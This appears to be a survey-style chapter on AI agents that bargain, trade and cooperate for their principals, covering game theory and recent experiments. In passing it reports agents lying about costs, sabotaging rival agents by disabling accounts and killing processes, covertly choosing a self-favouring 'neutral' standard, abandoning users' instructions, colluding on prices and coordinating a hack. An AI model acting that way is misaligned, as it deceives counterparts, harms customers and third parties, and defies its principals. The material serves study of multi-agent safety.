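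Economists can derive utilities from choices between gambles. Suppose Asha's utilities are 10 for Monday, 9 for Tuesday and 1 for Thursday, but her agent knows only the order. The agent can ask whether she would rather have Tuesday for certain or a lottery between Monday and Thursday, and adjust the odds until she has no preference. That happens when the chance of Monday is 8/9, because 8/9 × 10 + 1/9 × 1 = 9. The agent then knows that Tuesday's utility lies 8/9 of the way from Thursday's to Monday's. Few people would answer such questions to arrange a meeting, so an agent has to infer most preferences from remarks, past choices and whatever files it can read.

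### When the stated preferences leave a question open

An agent that works from incomplete information should notice when it doesn't know something. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests whether language models do. Suppose a reader likes a history book best, then a thriller, then a cookbook, then a volume of poetry. Her ranking doesn't show whether she would rather have the history and the poetry or the thriller and the cookbook. If the books are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1 to her, the thriller and the cookbook are better, by 17 to 11. If they are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1, the history and the poetry are better, by 11 to 5.

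The four models in the study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight OSS-120B, almost always picked the set that contained the favourite item, even when the choice was between one item and a set of 20. They seldom mentioned making an assumption. Across all question types, the models were much less accurate when the preferences left the answer open, and in several settings they almost never recognised that it was open.

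Prompts that offered "not enough information" as a possible answer helped, but not reliably. When the models had to determine whether a chain of stated preferences linked two options, Gemini got better at identifying cases that the preferences didn't settle, but Claude began to choose "not enough information" even when an answer existed. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they asked for a matching that met a strict standard of stability. The models often failed to identify when no such matching existed. They did so more often if the prompt allowed them to return nothing, but they also returned nothing for problems that had a solution.

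Newer models may do better, but an ordinary program can quickly determine whether a ranking settles a comparison or whether a stable matching exists. An agent could run such a program and go back to its principal whenever the program leaves the answer undetermined, using explicit calculation to decide what to ask rather than what to offer.

### Guessing from wealth

Someone who writes "I have a meeting in Chicago" hasn't told the agent how much to spend on the flight. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, found that many agents fill this gap with a guess based on the user's wealth. In 325,000 trials, 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes to 32 invented users. Half of the users were wealthy and half were in financial trouble, and they also differed in employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. All of them made the same requests,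 and the agents chose from the same lists of 200 options, with flights priced from $91 to $883.

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. These are some of the differences between the average prices recommended to the two groups when the agents could look up the user's profile:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
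| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Most of the difference came from steering wealthy users towards more expensive options. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights costing $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for the others. For insurance, their recommendations cost $172 more for wealthy users and $14 less for the others.

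The agents tended to offer wealthy users direct flights and better cabins, which they may well have wanted, and Priyanshu and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would have been worse off. The clearest evidence of a problem comes from trials in which users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to the others, but the difference was only $21 with GPT-5 and $20 with Opus 4.8. A numerical price limit nearly eliminated the difference in most of the capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a clear instruction prevents most of the steering, at least with better models, but users have to know to give one, and the agents rarely mentioned that they had passed over a cheaper option.

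Hiding the financial part of the profile also worked. It reduced differences on flights from between $92 and $198 to $17 or less. Hiding only the user's employment did not help. With GPT-5.5, it raised the difference in monthly insurance from $122 to $171, perhaps because the model then relied more on the financial details that remained.

Agents that could read only the user's emails still showed about a third of the difference on flights. Limiting how many emails they could open sometimes increased the difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was $91 when the agent could read the whole inbox and $175 when it could open only two messages. In 97 per cent of the trials with the two-message limit, the agent opened the two messages about money.

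*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, on a site that earned commission from sponsored products. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed it by at most 7 points.

In a negotiation, the same guess could cost the principal money and bring nothing better in return. A buyer's agent that assumes its principal can afford more may set its price limit too high, and a skilled seller will then win part of the difference.

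### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Even if every agent knew its own principal's preferences perfectly, the group might still be unable to tell whether Asha would lose more from meeting on Thursday than Carla would gain. The gambles used to measure Asha's utilities show only how her own options are spaced relative to each other. If she multiplied all her utilities by 100, or added 50 to each, she would accept the same gambles, so her choices don't show how strongly she feels compared with Carla.

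Some fairness standards avoid the comparison and others depend on it:

| Standard | Comparison between people |
|---|---|
| Envy-freeness, proportionality | None, because each party judges the shares by its own values |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions | None, because each party's gains stay on its own scale |
| Utilitarian and egalitarian rules | The size of one party's gain compared with another's |
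| Helping the worst-off party first | How well off one party is overall compared with another |

The last row's requirement differs from the one above it because a rich man and a poor man may gain equally from a deal while one's life is still going much better than the other's.

A designer who wants to use one of the more demanding rules can put everybody on a common scale, for example by scoring each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. But this assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally to everyone. Suppose two passengers want the last aisle seat, one because of severe back pain and the other out of a mild preference. Both score 1 with the seat and 0 without it, so the scale cannot distinguish them. Using the same range for everyone is easier to defend as a way to give people an equal say than as a measure of what they need.

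Money is another common scale, and VCG uses it, but the party that would pay the most may be the richest, to whom a dollar matters least. An agent that treats a wealthy user as less sensitive to price may be right about what the user would pay, but the group would be wrong to use that amount to measure how much the user benefits. Tomašev and colleagues propose equal budgets in a special currency, which remove the effect of wealth. But these budgets have the same weakness as the scale from 0 to 1, because someone who cares little about everything on offer has as much to spend as someone who cares a great deal.

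The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could confirm a comparison between two people's satisfaction, so anyone who makes one is adding a value judgement. Amartya Sen and others replied that rough comparisons are often enough. Most people would give the seat to the passenger with back pain without needing an exact scale. Unlike a voting rule, a language model could make rough judgements of this kind too. But once agents know that a mediator gives priority to pain, every agent has a reason to report that its principal has back pain. A rule that compares people therefore needs a way to check what their agents report.

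### What private price limits cost

Exaggeration is also a problem in the simplest possible negotiation, where one seller and one buyer bargain over one item. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile trades must then fail. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Each side knows its own limit but only the probabilities of the other's, and the two limits are statistically independent.
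- The ranges of possible limits overlap, so a trade is worthwhile for some pairs and not for others.
- Both sides care only about their expected gain in money.

Under these assumptions, no procedure has an equilibrium that meets all of the following conditions:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and never otherwise.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
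- No outsider puts in money.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including sealed bids, a mediator and a long conversation between two language models.

An example shows why the surplus from trade can fall short of what it takes to keep both sides honest. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with a value of $60 trades 60 per cent of the time, whenever the seller's cost is below $60. A buyer with a value of $61 could pretend that it was $60, trade just as often on the same terms, and gain an extra dollar per trade, or 60 cents on average. To keep this buyer honest, the procedure must give it an expected gain at least 60 cents higher than the $60 buyer's. Adding up these increments from zero gives a buyer with value v an expected gain of at least v²/200, which is $18 at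 a value of $60. This minimum averages $16.67 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must also get at least $16.67 on average. But the trades create an average surplus of only $16.67 per meeting, half of what the two sides need.

Without a subsidy, then, some trades have to fail. How many depends on the procedure. In a split-the-difference auction, the buyer and the seller each submit one sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade halfway between the two. In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described what is now its best-known equilibrium:

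buyer's bid = 2/3 × value + $8.33

seller's asking price = 2/3 × cost + $25

The bicycle's seller, who needs at least $60, asks for $65. A buyer who would pay up to $100 bids $75, and they trade at $70. A buyer who would pay up to $80 bids only $61.67, so there is no sale, although both would have gained from a price of $70. Under the two formulas, a trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25, a quarter of the range.

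Half of all random pairs have a worthwhile trade, but only 28 per cent of all pairs make one. The missed trades are the least valuable, so the loss of surplus is smaller than the loss of trades. Let d be the difference between value and cost as a fraction of the range. Its probability density is 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d), which is 1/6 over all worthwhile trades (d from 0 to 1) and 9/64 over the trades the auction makes (d from 1/4 to 1). The auction therefore captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 per cent. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in this uniform case no procedure can do better on average without a subsidy. The auction also has other equilibria that do much worse, including one in which buyers always bid $0, sellers always ask for $100, and nobody trades.

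The losses occur because each side gives up some small deals to get better terms on larger ones. A negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* shows an agent doing this. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a limit of 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. The seller rejected each offer, claiming it was below cost, though it had noted in its private reasoning that 25 would bring a profit. A buyer with a higher limit might have raised its offer again, but this one was already close to its limit, and there was no sale.

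Designers can sometimes escape the theorem by changing one of its assumptions. If sellers' costs never exceed $40 and buyers' values are never below $60, a fixed price of $50 suits every pair. The loss from missed trades also shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join the same auction, since a trader who demands too much loses the deal to a rival. Joint ownership helps too, because two partners who each own half of a business can use a suitable auction to transfer it to whoever values it more. Neither knows in advance whether it will be buying or selling, so neither has a clear reason to exaggerate in one direction. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews how markets have changed from trading floors to AI agents and concludes that new technology changes how much is lost to such impossibility results without removing them.

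Agents can also exceed the limit by being less selfish than the theorem assumes. But an agent that concedes too much costs its principal money, so the principal has a reason to replace it with a tougher one, and some of the extra deals may then disappear.

### When everyone can see the values

If trades fail because limits are private, disclosing them seems likely to help. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with their ten models in barter, in bargaining over a single price and in a split-the-difference auction. In each market they compared agents that knew only their own values, agents that had rough information about the others, and agents that knew everyone's exact values. The rough information was a ranking in the barter and the auction, and in the bargaining it was whether a mutually profitable price existed.

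In the auction, nine of the ten models did worse with exact values than with rankings. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash. These are some of the shares of the possible gains that the agents achieved:

| Model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

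If every profitable pair matched by the agents' prices had traded, they would have achieved over 99 per cent of the gains. The losses came from tougher prices, mostly in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a large surplus, because the two sides then had more to bargain over.

Game theory can also explain this, because when both limits are public, any price between them is an equilibrium of a one-shot auction between two traders, just as nearly any division is an equilibrium in Nash's demand game. A seller who aims for $95 and a buyer who aims for $65 each have a reasonable target, but they can't both get their price, and they have only one attempt. Disclosure removes the uncertainty that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem depends on, but it doesn't settle how the traders divide the surplus.

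The effect was different in barter, where the agents first have to find a good exchange. With two goods, exact values raised GPT-6 Luna's share of the possible gains by about 10 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by more than 13, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's by about 7. GPT-6 Sol could already find the best exchange from rankings, and it used the extra detail to make more counter-offers that raised its own gain and reduced the total. With ten goods, where good exchanges are harder to find, exact values helped nine of the ten models, and GPT-6 Sol's result hardly changed.

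When agents bargained over a single price, revealing their limits could produce more agreements on less equal terms. With four messages, two GPT-5.1 agents agreed 70 per cent of the time when they knew only that a deal was possible, and 93.3 per cent of the time when they knew both agents' price limits. But on a scale where an equal split scores 1, the average score of their agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

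These results also show why principals would resist disclosure. In a smaller auction experiment with four models, sellers got a larger share of the gains when only they were given the exact values, and a smaller share when only buyers were. Each side therefore does best when it knows the other's limits and keeps its own secret.

A market can instead give the exact values to a mediator. In a further barter experiment, a third copy of the same model proposed an exchange to maximise the total gains, and each trader privately accepted or rejected it. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum for all four models tested. Agents that negotiated directly did better with rankings alone. Erdogan and colleagues gave the mediator the true values, but in a real market it would have to ask the agents, and they would again have a reason to misreport their values.

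### What verification can repair

Some private facts leave records that others can check. A seller can show a supplier's invoice to prove its cost, and a buyer can show a competing offer. Disclosure may then spread without anyone requiring it. A seller with a cost of $60 has a reason to show the invoice, to explain why it can't accept $55. If sellers with high costs do so, buyers will assume that the silent ones have lower costs, and sellers with average costs will then want to prove theirs too. This works only if sellers can easily prove their costs and buyers know they can. Other private facts leave no such record, and no document shows how much Asha dislikes Thursdays. Agents can use cryptography to compare two secret limits and reveal only whether they overlap, but this doesn't verify that the limits they entered are true.

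In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out what different kinds of evidence can achieve. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent each estimate what a product is worth to the buyer. Suppose the seller promises to leave the buyer 20 per cent of that value, and the buyer tells its agent to insist on the same share. The seller and buyer agree on a fair share, but each agent applies it to its own estimate.

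Suppose the product is worth either $100 or $300 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller's data indicate the right figure 78 per cent of the time and the buyer's 72 per cent, as in one of Xie's examples. If the seller's data indicate $300 and the buyer's indicate $100, the seller's agent estimates an average value of $256 and asks for 80 per cent of it, or $205. The buyer's agent estimates $156 and will pay at most $125. The agents don't trade, although both followed the same rule honestly.

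Evidence about the seller's data can narrow this gap. If the buyer's agent can confirm what those data indicate, it can combine them with its own, raise its estimate to $216 and pay up to $173. That is still below $205, so the seller would have to lower its price as well.

A price of $205 could come from the seller's promised pricing rule or from a program that searches for the most the buyer will pay. A secure record of which code produced the price can rule out such a search. Xie distinguishes this record from proof of which customer data the code used and from proof of what each principal authorised its agent to do. The Agent Payments Protocol, a Google standard for purchases by agents, already records the user's authorisation in signed form. None of this can prove what the product is worth to the buyer, or that 20 per cent is a fair share.

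Verification can also change the instructions that principals give. In another of Xie's examples, a buyer who can't check the seller's conduct tells its agent to demand at least 25 per cent of the value, and the seller lets its agent choose prices freely. When the buyer can verify the seller's restraint, the seller commits to the lower, more widely acceptable price and the buyer demands only 5 per cent. The seller's payoff rises by 29 per cent, before subtracting the cost of verification. The example proves only that such a change is possible, since Xie chose the numbers and ran no experiments.

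Sellers may still provide too little verification, because a seller who pays for it profits from any additional sales but has no reason to count what the buyer saves on investigating. They may also provide too much, since verification can raise the price of a sale that would have happened anyway. If a buyer would have bought at $125, and proof of the seller's data persuades the buyer's agent to pay $173, the seller gains $48 at the buyer's expense and no additional trade takes place.

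## Do agreements last when agents adapt, ally or disagree about fairness?

Verification can confirm what two agents agreed, but it doesn't give either a reason to keep the agreement. Contracts and mediators can provide one if someone enforces them. Without enforcement, an agreement lasts only while each side gains more from keeping it than from breaking it, and this can change whenever an agent learns something new or finds a better partner.

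### How patience sustains cooperation

Suppose the two collectors who trade by post expect to swap every month. An honest swap gives each of them 1, cheating an honest partner gives 1.5, and mutual cheating gives 0. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, sending the promised item until someone sends junk, and then sending junk forever. As in Rubinstein's bargaining model, a payoff one month later is worth only δ times as much.

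Permanent honesty is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). A collector who cheats today gets 1.5 and then nothing. Honesty therefore pays if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, or δ ≥ 1/3

The same reasoning works for any Prisoner's Dilemma. Let T be the payoff from cheating an honest partner, R the payoff from mutual honesty and P the payoff from mutual cheating. Honesty pays if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

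*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the traditional payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, which give a threshold of 1/2.

The factor δ can also include the chance of another swap. If the collectors are perfectly patient but have only a 25 per cent chance of trading again, δ is 0.25 and each does better by cheating now.

Grim trigger is a credible threat, because sending junk is the best response to a partner who will always send junk. But one lost parcel can end cooperation permanently. If 2 per cent of parcels get lost and the collectors can't tell a lost parcel from a broken promise, their cooperation will end after about 25 swaps on average. More forgiving strategies keep cooperation going longer, but they also punish occasional cheating less.

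When both collectors know which swap is last, neither has a reason to be honest in it. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the swap before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier swap. Language-model agents follow this reasoning only partway. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* fitted a formula to the choices and written reasoning of agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. In the formula, an agent gives steadily less weight to the others' payoffs as the last round approaches, and almost none as soon as another agent deviates.

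### Many equilibria and moving targets

Patience makes honesty possible, but also many other outcomes. Suppose one collector sends junk every third month and the other puts up with it. Their average payoffs are about 1.17 and 0.5. Both are better off than if they always cheated each other, so with enough patience this lopsided arrangement is also an equilibrium. Folk theorems show that the same is true of almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure against hostile opponents. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that this theory establishes which outcomes can last, but not which one a particular group of adaptive agents will reach.

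That is hard to predict because each agent is part of the others' environment. When one agent changes its behaviour, the best response to it changes too. For example, the freight engine had trained without rivals and then lost most of its jobs to them.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that an agent's training partners can determine whether it learns to cooperate. They trained small neural networks on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Networks learned to cooperate when they played half of their games against another learning network and half against simple fixed strategies, without being told which they were facing. Networks that trained only against another learner learned to always cheat, and so did networks that were told who their opponent was.

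Weis and colleagues explain the result in steps. Varied opponents teach a network to work out whom it is facing and adapt during the game. An opponent can exploit a network that adapts by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two networks that have learned to exploit others this way meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The result is encouraging, but it comes from tiny networks in a single game and depends on a mix of opponents that no developer controls after deployment.

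Agents that are too similar have the opposite problem, because they all change their behavior at once. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate. They settled on the same strategy and then all defected together, which lowered everyone's rewards. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Many wrote programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second, and in one run the agents sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted.

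### When both sides are fair but disagree

Agents can also fail to cooperate when each is trying to be fair. In the earlier example with goods A and B, the Nash solution gives the agents utilities of (400, 200), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives (353, 212). If agent 1 insists on the Nash solution, agent 2 insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and neither gives way, both get nothing, even though the solutions differ by only 12 points of utility for agent 2. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that this can happen even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent.

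Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested the problem with learning agents. One of their games is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers:

| | Agent 2: Bach | Agent 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

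The utilitarian rule picks Bach, because the total payoff is 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian rule picks Stravinsky, because the worse-off agent gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash solution is to choose between the concerts with a fair coin toss, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Agents that follow different respectable standards can therefore fail to coordinate. If agent 1 is utilitarian and agent 2 is egalitarian, agent 1 will always go to Bach and agent 2 to Stravinsky.

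Stastny and colleagues used four environments. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's. The other two, repeated Bach or Stravinsky and a modified Coin Game, have several ways to cooperate, and the players prefer different ones. In the modified Coin Game, players can collect some coins only by acting together, and one player benefits more from those coins. A player who wants a more equal result will therefore sometimes take a coin for itself.

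When agents that had trained separately were paired, they generally cooperated if there was one obvious way to do so. In the other two games, pairs that shared a standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different standards did much worse. In the modified Coin Game, some agents treated a move towards equality as cheating and punished it by blocking all the coins.

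The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which accepts more than one standard. If its partner seems to be following another acceptable standard, the agent picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that no standard on the list would justify. These are the scores in the modified Coin Game, where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best result under one of the standards:

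| First agent's standard | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the two agents held different fairness standards, they scored 0.12 in one pairing and 0.92 with the standards swapped. This is probably because each agent in the low-scoring pairing held the standard that favoured its own side, and the swap gave each the standard that favoured the other. If principals choose the standards, we should expect the low-scoring pairing.

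Being flexible also exposes an agent to exploitation. Suppose agent 2 in the concert game accepts either standard. Agent 1 gets 3 on average if it is equally flexible, but 4 if it insists on Bach. Agent 2 likewise gains by insisting on Stravinsky against a flexible partner, which raises its payoff from an average of 1.5 to 2. If both insist, both get 0. Stastny and colleagues prove that no policy can completely escape this trade-off between being exploited and failing to agree.

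Later work has produced better tests and partial solutions. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) describes a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which two players can both reach the same neutral province. Giving it to either player is an efficient equilibrium, but each player prefers to get it. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) lets agents choose among equilibria by applying a bargaining solution and following a shared random signal. This works once the agents have agreed on a bargaining solution, but the paper compares four, and the agents could disagree about which to use.

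Language models have had similar trouble. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which models cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as Bach or Stravinsky. More recent models are better at ending a dispute, though not always impartially. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without mentioning the others. The agents soon began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and running scripts that killed rival processes. But with Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce.

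In several of those runs, the agents agreed to let a performance contest decide. The agent working in the language Rust picked this seemingly neutral standard because it privately reasoned that Rust would probably win. It also reasoned that it should avoid looking as if it had shopped around for a favourable measure. The agreement held, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

### Who teams up with whom

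With three or more agents, a subgroup may do better by leaving, as in the majority vote where any two parties could take everything and the core was empty. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) calls a division into teams Nash-stable if no single agent would rather work alone or join another team, even a team that doesn't want that agent. Several agents could still gain by leaving a Nash-stable division together, which the core rules out.

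In their model, a team's value is the average of its best scores in mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, minus a coordination cost that rises quickly with size. The members share this value equally. Guo and colleagues prove that agents who move one at a time will reach a stable division under certain conditions, the most important of which are:

- Any two teams an agent could be in are either equally good for it or differ by at least a minimum amount.
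- The agent's errors of judgement are less than half that amount, and it always answers the same question the same way.
- Every move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of all the teams.

Each move then increases the total, which cannot rise forever, so the moves eventually stop. The models in the experiments did not meet the second condition, because their estimated errors were between 0.14 and 0.22, while half of the minimum difference was 0.04. Guo and colleagues therefore also derive a probability of stability from how consistently agents answer. For their best prompt, the lower bound on this probability was 35 per cent.

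The experiments covered 2,400 episodes with six agents, two on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. With a plain prompt, the agents reached a stable division 41.8 per cent of the time. This rose to 58.4 per cent with general step-by-step reasoning, and to 73.2 per cent with a prompt that took them through skills, gaps, value and coordination costs. In one failed episode, an agent kept joining and leaving the same team because its stated preference kept changing.

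But "stable" here means only that no agent says it would move. By the paper's formula, all six agents would do best alone. Each would get more than 0.5 by itself and less than 0.2 in any pair, so every team should break up. The better prompt made the agents' answers more consistent, but the experiment doesn't show that they had found teams worth staying in.

### Collusion

An agreement can be stable because those it harms have no part in it. In one game from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and each has a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they get the same shares and each gains 0.9. The prompt explained this advantage, and the agents learned to bid low. The paper calls this cooperation, but the network operator's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2.

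Collusion is stable cooperation that harms people outside the agreement. Suppose two sellers of the same product both charge a high price and split the customers. Neither seller is worse off than under competition, no other arrangement would help one without hurting the other, and they share the profit equally. The agreement is good by these standards of bargaining theory, unless the customers count as parties.

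Patience sustains collusion just as it sustains honest swaps. If n sellers share a profit of 1 per period, each gets 1/n. A seller that slightly undercuts the others gets almost the whole profit once, and then nothing if they respond with a price war. Collusion therefore lasts if the discounted value of continuing to share, (1/n)/(1 − δ), is at least 1, where δ is the discount factor. This requires δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

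Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested such predictions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. The prompts set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. Nobody told the agents to collude:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
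| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient, one larger model and one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory, although three sellers reached higher prices than two did. Customers did not benefit when the sellers' models differed in size, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

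Having many sellers does not always prevent price coordination, however. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. Copies of one model may settle on the same price especially easily without communicating.

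The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that chose a price every period, after seeing the full history of their rivals' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. When agents with different set-ups competed, prices sometimes never settled. One agent kept returning to a high price and the other kept undercutting it, though both prices stayed above cost. An auditor who looked for a fixed equilibrium price would miss this pattern.

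Collusion can extend beyond rival sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, without any agreement between them. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a company could profit by selling pricing agents that are good at jointly keeping prices high. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* includes a non-market case in which OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

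Long memories and visible records help the collectors trust each other, but they also help sellers detect and punish a price cut. A platform may therefore want to show buyers a seller's record of honest deliveries while hiding rivals' recent prices from the sellers' agents.

### Agents that can be copied, simulated or redesigned

Game theory developed around players who cannot read each other's minds. Hadfield and Koh point out that software agents might be able to read each other's code, which makes new kinds of equilibrium possible. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that receives the other's code before acting, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this allows cooperation even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. For example, each collector could submit a program that sends the item only if the other program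 is identical to itself.

That solution is fragile, because two programs that differ by one comma will cheat each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run the other side's program instead of comparing its text. One such program sends the item with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so it always ends, and both items arrive. With ε = 0.1, the chain takes ten program runs on average.

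Against this program, a collector who always sends junk gets 1.5 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Cheating brings no gain if 1.5ε ≤ 1, so 1 − ε must be at least 1/3. This is the same threshold as for δ in the monthly swaps, because the chain of simulations works like a repeated game inside the computer, but here the collectors need to meet only once.

With three players, each simulation can start two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Then almost any outcome that gives every player more than it could secure alone becomes an equilibrium. They prove that without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes cannot be reached in equilibrium.

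Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can take part in such games. The best model, o4-mini, predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether a short program would always cooperate with a cooperative partner, even without comments or descriptive class names. Being able to read the code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it when agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. The agents had instructions to cooperate, to deceive or simply to maximise their score. In a simulation where successful types spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game.

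Most negotiating agents are not short programs, and nobody can read a large neural network's strategy from its weights. The other side could still run a copy of the agent, but that would reveal private information. A buyer with a copy of the bicycle seller's agent could hold a thousand practice negotiations with it and learn that it will accept $60. An agent would also need proof that the program it examined is the one that will act.

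Principals can also redesign their agents before a negotiation. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a game in which principals first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. Suppose the agents always split the difference between their limits. If the seller's honest limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100, the bicycle sells for $80. If the seller builds an agent that truly won't accept less than $90, the price rises to $95. If the buyer also builds one that won't pay more than $70, there is no sale. People have long hired tough negotiators to get better deals, but principals can make software agents as stubborn as they like.

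Memory is another design choice. An agent might avoid recording something, or leave notes for later versions of itself, and Hadfield and Koh note that economists don't yet have a settled equilibrium concept for such players. These choices affect whether agreements last. Grim trigger's threat of permanent punishment, for example, has no force if a cheat's principal can replace it with a fresh copy under a new name. Hadfield and Koh consider registering every agent to an identified person or firm, so that a broken promise stays on the principal's record. They also ask whether an agent that breaks a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever, since a permanent record can punish accidents as harshly as grim trigger does.

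## How can these methods help people deliberate?

In bargaining and voting, the parties' preferences usually stay fixed. Asha still prefers Monday after the vote, even if her agent settles for Tuesday. In deliberation, people discuss a question before they decide it, and they may change their minds. Suppose a town is debating whether to close its high street to cars, and one resident objects because she drives her disabled father to the chemist. She may support the plan once somebody suggests an exemption for disabled people. If the town had voted without discussing the plan, she would have voted no. A bargainer would have asked what she wanted in return for a yes.

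Some governments hold citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Assemblies are slow and expensive, and only a few people can take part. Language models can process far more opinions than a human facilitator can, so researchers have combined these models with voting rules to help larger groups find common ground.

### The Habermas Machine

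The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it mediates in a group of about five people:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
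2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
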